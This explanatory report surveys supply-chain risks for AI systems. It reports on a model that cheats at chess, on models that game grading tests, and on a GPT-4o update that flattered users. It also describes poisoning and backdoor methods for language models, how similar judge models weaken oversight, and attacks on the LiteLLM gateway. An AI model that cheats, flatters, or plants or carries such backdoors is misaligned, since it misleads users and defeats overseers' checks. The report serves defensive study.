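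In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They chose a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

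The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was similar when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a backdoor that switched off refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

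The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from this first stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiments remove one reason to think that large models are safe from poisoning, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a model on a public hub.

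### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer behaviour that appears nowhere in the training examples, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a student model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

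Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary prose, and their results show that training data can pass a safety screen and still change a model's behaviour. They instructed their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. Filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically clear for owls. The preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even when the original sentences insulted them.

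More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A third student learned from a teacher that cheated at chess, and tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word fragment, which contain more information than the text alone, so these two results are weaker evidence about the danger of downloading a text dataset.

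*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed shift in its internal activity that moves its answers toward the teacher's. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter counting only to 48.8%.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their experiments, it disappeared when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, and it depended heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model learned a preference for wolves under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen.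 This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely to affect a finished product, but it also means that a trait can stay hidden until someone happens to recreate the training conditions, much like a backdoor.

### Two harmless datasets that interact

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than dilute it. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model fine-tuned on them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

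The team then added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the student answered in German on 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the result. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. When the team removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared.

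They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B | Answers like a person of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading test, Qwen3-8B | Gives harmful or hostile answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
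| Digits with a white patch and a wrong label, small image classifier | Misreads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest result. Its trigger was a system prompt that openly asked the model to make a grading script pass. Developers use such prompts in training to keep bad behaviour tied to an explicit request. The untrained model scored 4.3%, and the researchers reported each training run at its worst point. Under an ordinary prompt, the student trained on the mixture scored 4.5%, so a routine test would have found nothing.

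#### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, the penalised method that earlier divided the weight between the oxygen reading and the order record. Here the two features are the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), with weights *t* and *g*. The poisoned examples contain both features and carry the trait, so they push *t* + *g* towards 1. The clean examples contain only the task and lack the trait, so they push *t* towards 0. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the fitted weights minimise

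*P*(1 − *t* − *g*)² + (*a* + *qN*)*t*² + *cg*²

The penalties *a* and *c* keep the student close to the original model, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the trigger's weight:

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

The task fills most of the prompt and the trigger is a single name, so the student can fit the data with a smaller adjustment if it attributes the trait to the task. That makes *a* much smaller than *c*. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration, which gives these weights:

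| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Weight on task | Weight on trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated task | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000, same task | 0.00 | 0.25 |

An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so only the weight on the trigger matters. A student trained only on poisoned data associates German with number lists. Adding clean lists rules out that association, leaving the name as the only explanation for the German.

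This fits the broad pattern but not every detail. For perfectly matched clean data, the formula predicts the strongest effect when about half the examples are poisoned, but the effect in the experiment with 30,000 lists peaked at 30%. Without clean data, the formula keeps the trigger's weight near 0.03 regardless of the amount of poison, yet Gemma learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The formula also predicts that unrelated data has no effect. That held for the German lists, but in the grading experiment a common set of general instructions raised the share of harmful answers from 6.7% to 9.7%.

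The results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. A likely reason is that their mixtures always included many examples without the trigger, so the contrast was always present. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and the image classifier, mostly with LoRA. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it still learned to answer in German, but in most runs it later stopped doing so.

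Suppose the developer of the hospital's small model buys training summaries from two suppliers, and only one prints its company name at the top of each page. If that supplier's summaries carry an unwanted trait, each collection could look harmless when tested alone, but a model trained on both could learn to associate the trait with the company name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining sources, though they have not tested this. The developer should also test a model trained on the full mixture, because testing each collection separately can miss the effect.

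### The argument over open-weight models

The House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after seven months of looking into why American companies build on Chinese *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data.

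US companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to the findings summarised in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accept that hosting the models in the US makes it much less likely that customers' data will go directly to China.

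Downloaded weights also stay the same until the user replaces them, whereas a provider can update a rented model at any time. The user can examine the downloaded model's internal calculations too. Janizek and colleagues needed that access for their shortcut tests and could not get it from commercial models. But the user cannot tell from the weights alone what was in the training data, and hub pages often leave that out, whatever country the model comes from.

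The committees worry most that companies will find these models hard to trace and remove. A developer can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Bot Mutiny quotes the committees as saying that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Accounting records don't help trace the models either. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

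The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment became so common that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. These are one company's estimates, and a firm with fewer engineers might take longer, but they suggest that the difficulty depends more on how deeply a model is embedded than on where it was made. A hospital that had tuned its alert thresholds around an American model would face much the same work to replace it.

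### What a buyer can check

*Behavioural tests* run the model on many inputs and examine the outputs. They find common faults well but often miss rare triggers. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one in 100,000 nurses' summaries, a test on 10,000 summaries has less than a 10% chance of including the phrase. The hospital would need to test about 300,000 summaries for a 95% chance. An attacker could also choose a phrase that no nurse would write.

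Testers can try inputs that resemble a suspected trigger, but this may not reveal a backdoor. In the grading experiment, the model gave harmful answers 9.5% of the time when the system prompt was similar to the trigger, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. But the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when given a near copy of the trigger.

*Lineage tests* compare a model's weights with those of candidate originals to find which one it came from. If a developer used LoRA with a rank of 8, subtracting the right original from the finished model leaves matrices with a rank of at most 8, which would practically never happen with two unrelated models. Full fine-tuning leaves no exact signature, but the weights usually stay close to their starting values. These tests need both sets of weights, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder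 its internal units without changing its behaviour. The tests also miss distillation into a model with a different starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently between models with the same origin, but can pass between different ones if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects.

Once the hospital knows the original model, it can run both models on the same summaries and study where they disagree. This *comparison with the base model* helps to show what the last developer changed. It doesn't reveal faults that were already in the original, such as the dialysis error, because both models have them and give the same answers.

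Better tools may come from research on distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can identify a subliminally transferred trait even when the investigator doesn't know in advance what to look for. The method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. Its developers have so far tested it on one small model, and they leave backdoors to future work. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it, but a buyer can test that model only if the seller names it.

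A buyer who still suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, and that the rate depended on how they had planted it. They could measure the decline because they knew the trigger, but a buyer who doesn't know it cannot tell whether the extra training has worked.

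## Hosted models, gateways and software packages

The weights that the invented hospital downloaded stay on its own computers. Its other language model summarises the nurses' notes. This is a *hosted model*, meaning that a provider runs it and the hospital reaches it over a network. Each request passes through eight stages, and a change at any of them can alter the summary.

| Stage | What happens | What can change |
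|---|---|---|
| Library | Code in the hospital's program packs the notes and instructions into a request | A new version adds fields or alters default settings |
| Gateway | Software that passes requests to one or more hosted models picks a provider and translates the request | The translation drops or moves text, or a rule picks another model |
| Provider | The provider directs the request to a machine that runs the model | A new model takes over the old name, or the request reaches the wrong type of machine |
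| Prompt template | Code joins the instructions and notes into one text, with markers between the parts | The markers differ from those the model saw in training |
| Tokenizer | Code splits the text into numbered fragments called *tokens* | A different split gives the model different numbers |
| Numerical code | Chips combine the tokens with the weights and score every possible next token | The provider switches chips, precision or the order of the sums |
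| Sampling | Code picks the next token from the scores, over and over until the answer is complete | The provider alters the rule for picking |
| Parsing | The hospital's program extracts the summary from the answer | The model starts to format its answers differently |

The hospital writes the parsing code and chooses the versions of the library and the gateway. It cannot see the five stages in between.

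Sampling shows how much a setting can matter. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, the usual rule picks it with probability

exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. For example, a sentence about a patient might have only two possible last words, "stable", with a score of 2, and "unstable", with a score of 1. The model picks "unstable" 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 27% at a temperature of 1. If the hospital's program doesn't set the temperature, a new default in the library or at the provider could cause that increase.

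Even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the token with the highest score, the same request often gets different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 from left to right, but to 1,010 if the computer adds the two fours first. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and common numerical code adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size.

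In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team rewrote the numerical code so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly. With ordinary code, the wording of a patient's summary can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

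### Updates under the same name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published the first widely read measurement of changes in a hosted model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at classifying numbers as prime or not prime fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

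Both figures exaggerate the loss of ability. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and much of the second drop came from the test's failure to remove them. An early draft of the study tested only prime numbers and reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model could produce such a fall just by changing its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime". But for a team whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, a change in formatting mattered about as much as a loss of ability.

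On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A customer with far fewer tests could easily have missed the change too. Builders of programming agents whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed in 2026 were still describing surprises from provider updates.

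Customers can often choose between a dated version of a model and an *alias*, a name such as "claude-sonnet-latest" that always points to the newest version. An alias gives customers new models automatically, but tianpan.co's *The Model Migration That Broke Your Prompt Cache Without Warning* (2026) warns that it also lets the provider change a customer's system when the customer has changed nothing. A dated name keeps the customer on one version until the provider retires it. It normally fixes the weights, but not the hardware or code that runs them.

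### The same weights at different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so it is possible to compare how they run them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with that of the published weights. Eleven of the services produced a measurably different distribution of answers, though not necessarily a worse one. A customer who tested the model at one host and then moved to a cheaper one would therefore need to test it again.

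Differences between hosts sometimes lower a model's quality. *Open Weight LLMs Exhibit Inconsistent Performance Across Providers* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition at many hosts. The model scored 93.3% at several hosts but 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft employee traced the gap to an older version of the software that ran the model. That version ignored the setting for how much the model should reason before answering, so customers who asked for high effort got medium effort and no error message.

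A company can also damage the output of its own model. Anthropic described three such faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025), after weeks of complaints about its Claude models:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Later messages from an affected user were likely to reach the same wrong servers.
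- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. They occasionally gave a high score to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the answer to an English question.
- **Token selection.** Also in late August, engineers improved the sampling code and removed an old workaround that they thought it no longer needed. This exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's AI chips, which could make the model miss the most likely next token. The fault came and went with the batch size and with unrelated changes to the code.

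Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of high demand, and its account suggests that the decline was accidental. The three faults overlapped and affected different users on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The company's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the causes, but the account is unusually specific and unflattering to the company. The weights never changed, so choosing a dated version did not protect customers.

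### When the gateway is at fault

Teams use a gateway to switch providers, control spending and keep logs without rewriting their programs. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, is one of the most widely used. The project has published 17 posts labelled as incident reports, a rare public record of how such software fails.

Most of the accidental faults in early 2026 were visible. In February, for example, a change meant for OpenAI's software added an empty setting to requests for *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent text. Servers running vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, rejected every such request for about three hours.

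#### July 2026: correct answers at a higher price

The silent fault of July 2026 began with changes at other organisations. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) traces it to 28 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, the first Claude model to accept new system instructions mid-conversation. On the same day, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began to send such instructions, but its changelog did not mention them.

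Older models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, rejected these requests. Claude Code normally uses the version number in a model's name to determine what the model can accept. But some customers had given their models aliases with no version number, so Claude Code treated those models as supporting all the newest features. One customer fixed the errors by moving every system instruction to the top of the conversation and asked LiteLLM to adopt the fix. LiteLLM released it on 4 July.

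The fix interfered with *prompt caching*, in which a provider stores the result of processing the start of a conversation and charges less for reusing it. The provider can reuse the result only if the next request begins with exactly the same text. The fix made each new instruction change the beginning, so the provider had to process almost the whole conversation again about every three turns. For the customers who reported the fault, the share of text that came from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two to three times.

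Anthropic's prices explain the size of the increase. Reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, and writing one costs at least 1.25 times. If every token that misses the cache is written at the lower write rate, the average input price is 0.1*h* + 1.25(1 − *h*) times the normal price, where *h* is the share of tokens read from the cache. This average is 0.22 when *h* is 90%, 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%, so a fall from 90% to between 45% and 25% multiplies input costs by about three and a half to four and a half. The total bill rose less, presumably because the answers cost the same as before.

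Throughout, requests returned a success code and a correct answer. LiteLLM had tested the fix only with single requests, which cannot reveal a caching fault because there is no earlier conversation to reuse. The reviewer saw a small patch with passing tests. A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported the fault on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a correction on 10 July. It now runs long conversations against the real services to check that the cache still works. It also checks Anthropic's documentation daily for changes to catch new features early, which seems sensible when a supplier may not announce them.

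#### September 2026: two faults at once

The outage of September 2026 began with a one-line change on 24 August. When a request fails, LiteLLM tries again and keeps a note of the failed attempt. The new line passed each note through an existing function that made a copy without passwords and keys. Because each note contained a reference to the list of all the notes, the function copied the whole list every time, and the stored record roughly doubled with each retry. A one-kilobyte record that doubles 25 times takes up more than 33 gigabytes.

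The fault caused an outage for one customer, and LiteLLM found that the outage required two conditions at the same time. The customer's model provider kept failing, which caused the retries, and the gateway could not reach Redis, a fast data store, so it wrote the growing record to a log at every completed request. One process used 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's users received thousands of errors between 7 and 9 September. A test that switched off only the provider or only Redis might well have missed the fault.

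LiteLLM's developers had merged a fix on 3 September but did not include it in the version they marked as stable two days later. They had underestimated the fault, although an internal ticket had correctly described the growth. The corrected release, *v1.100.1*, contained only that fix, so customers could install it without accepting other changes.

### March 2026: entry through a security scanner

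Each LiteLLM release also depends on the tools that build it. The maintainers used a program called Trivy to scan their code for security problems. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected the version labels of a Trivy component to a malicious release on 19 March 2026.

LiteLLM had not *pinned* Trivy to an exact version, so its build system fetched the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two other weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new releases were stored there permanently. The scanner could therefore read passwords it did not need.

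On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The versions stayed available for about 40 minutes. They searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent any they found to the attackers. The malware was meant to stay hidden, but it ran whenever Python started and, because of a programming mistake, started Python again each time, so one user's machine soon ran out of memory. The user investigated and published the discovery. Without the mistake, the attack might have lasted much longer.

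LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that customers who ran the official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were safe because the image pins its components. Others could have installed a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, since many tools for building AI agents install it automatically. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, a figure that counts possible exposures rather than confirmed break-ins.

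A program can avoid some of these risks by having fewer dependencies. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the package that the AI company Mistral provides for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through the package.

### October 2026: the official pipeline publishes malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated its build steps, replaced its passwords and began to sign its Docker images. But on 21 October, its release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The maintainers' first updates were partly wrong, and two days later they replaced them with a final account, Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds the times of some events.

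1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon removed the file and noted that they had to cancel the key, but nobody did.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system. It held an access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site that stores its code. The agents only needed to propose changes to the code, but the token gave control over all of it.
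3. The attacker used the owner's token to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a lookalike account, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker switched off the rule with the owner's token.
5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The malicious package reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC.

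A release normally needs approval from a special account that works only on a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the maintainers had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. Jensen and Wang note that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. The company's more basic failure was to give its most powerful token to an experimental tool and then leave the tool's leaked key active for more than four months.

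A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the malware at 12:06, and the maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. Users who had asked for the Docker version labelled "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious one during that time. The publisher can move such a label, even "main-stable", to a new file at any moment.

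The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims could be much smaller, because automatic build systems often download the same package many times. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### What stolen gateway credentials expose

A gateway needs a key for every provider it contacts. One successful attack can therefore expose all of a company's accounts with model providers, as NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the October malware took these keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud passwords, browser passwords and the keys that programmers use to reach other machines. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on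 the computer, even one that never used LiteLLM.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals who do this run AI services at the victim's expense. The hospital would have a bigger worry than money, because the nurses' notes pass through the gateway. An intruder who controlled it could read the notes, or send the requests to a different model and change the summaries.

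Some operators leave their gateways open, so an attacker needs no malware to get in. In September 2026, Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key (*Off Guard*, 2026).

### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* ties a file to its publisher. The publisher computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not to check what the file does.

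Checking signatures could have protected users in March, because the attackers uploaded their packages from outside the official process and did not control a signing key, but many users don't check. In October, the publisher's own pipeline signed the malicious release, so even a user who checked would have found a valid signature and installed the malware.

In November, LiteLLM stopped storing a permanent signing key and moved to a method that ties each signature to the identity of the build process. Attackers now have no key to steal, but they can still produce valid signatures if they take over the build process. A more direct check is to compare the finished package with the public source code, as LiteLLM did after the March attack for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. The same comparison would probably have exposed version 1.107.0, since its code came from another account, but few customers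 have time to repeat it for every package they install.

### Model files that can run code

A file of pretrained weights can be as dangerous as a software package. Many older model files use *pickle*, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include calls to functions. Whoever made the file chose those functions, so loading it can run harmful code before the model makes any predictions.

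*Safetensors*, a format from Hugging Face, removes this possibility. The file starts with a list of each array's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has also limited pickle files to a short list of approved functions by default.

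Older versions of PyTorch offered the same protection as an option, but a flaw in it let a malicious file run code anyway. A hospital that pinned one of those versions and turned the option on would be less safe than it believed. Safer formats also don't protect against malicious code in the extra Python files that some models need, and they don't help detect a backdoor in the weights.

### Pinning and the wait for security fixes

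Pinning a dependency by version number gives weak protection if someone can attach that number to a different file, as the attackers did with Trivy's labels. Pinning the file's hash as well is stronger, because the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM received neither the March nor the October malware.

They also received no security fixes. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) passed on advice to install a LiteLLM patch immediately. Six days later, the newest version was the malicious one. A team with automatic updates switched on would have received the fix and then the malware. Moving to a specific corrected version and pinning it would have avoided both the flaws and the malware.

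One compromise is to wait before installing any new version. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a "cooldown period" for the packages that LiteLLM itself uses. Waiting one day would have avoided both malicious releases, since each was available for less than three hours. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. In March, a user who had installed the malware found it, and in October, a researcher at a security firm did. If nearly everyone waited, finding malware would depend mostly on security firms.

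Waiting to install a fix has become more dangerous, because attackers can use AI to compare the corrected version with the old one and work out what the flaw was. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix, not when it publishes a warning. In October it gave its paying customers the fix for one critical flaw three weeks before everyone else. The private release lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure that every customer had installed it. Staff also had to build and test every version twice while publishing many more fixes than usual. That rush was also why they had relaxed the approval rule before the attack.

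A reasonable policy for the hospital is to pin everything by hash, wait a few days before installing ordinary updates, and install urgent security fixes within hours, once they have been checked against the maintainers' own warning. Small releases like version 1.100.1 make this easier because there is less to test. But somebody has to read the warnings every day. A hospital that cannot spare anyone may be safer with a gateway run by a specialist firm, although it would then depend on that firm's updates.

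Even a pinned gateway can stop working properly when the software around it changes. In May, Claude Code's new instructions caused errors for customers who had not changed their gateways. In September, Anthropic announced that "auto mode", in which Claude Code decides when to ask for permission, would become the default on the 25th. The mode relies on specific behaviour from the provider's service, which LiteLLM and some other gateways did not pass on correctly. LiteLLM first published a fix on 22 September, in a test version, so its customers had three days before the switch to install an update or change their settings.

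## When shared components make failures coincide

Careful pinning and updating cannot remove every fault, so the invented hospital might add a second language model that compares each summary with the nurses' notes. Engineers call it *redundancy* when a second part guards against the failure of the first. It protects patients only if the two models fail on different notes.

Suppose that each model, working alone, misses a sign of danger in 1% of cases. If *p* is this miss rate and *r* is the correlation between the two models' misses, both miss the same sign with probability

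*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both models would miss if they were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Misses per million cases | Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
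| 0 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3,070 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 6,040 | 60% |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses about 31 times as common as they would be if the models' misses were independent. The reviewing model still catches 99% of danger signs overall, but only 69% of those the first model missed.

A few shared blind spots can produce such a correlation. If about 3 cases in 1,000 contain something neither model can recognise, and all other misses are independent, *r* is already 0.3. Two models with the same base weights could easily share that many misses, since fine-tuning can leave an inherited fault in both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once because they share a component or weakness.

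Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual models are more reliable. If each model missed 20% of cases instead of 1%, a correlation of 0.3 would only about double the joint miss rate, from 4% to 8.8%.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

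Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would share many mistakes. Question format matters too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces the largest part of the pattern it found across models to a preference for certain answer letters. Little remained after the researchers rotated the options.

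Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested what similarity does to a reviewer. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The study cannot prove that similarity caused the leniency. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

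#### Results from 2026

Newer models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of the problems.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, two groups of three models might each face four equally common kinds of question. In the first group, no model fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In the second, all three models fail on the first kind, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and the failures of every pair have zero correlation.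 Yet the three models are never all wrong on the same question in the first group, while in the second they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Adding reviewers therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

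*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

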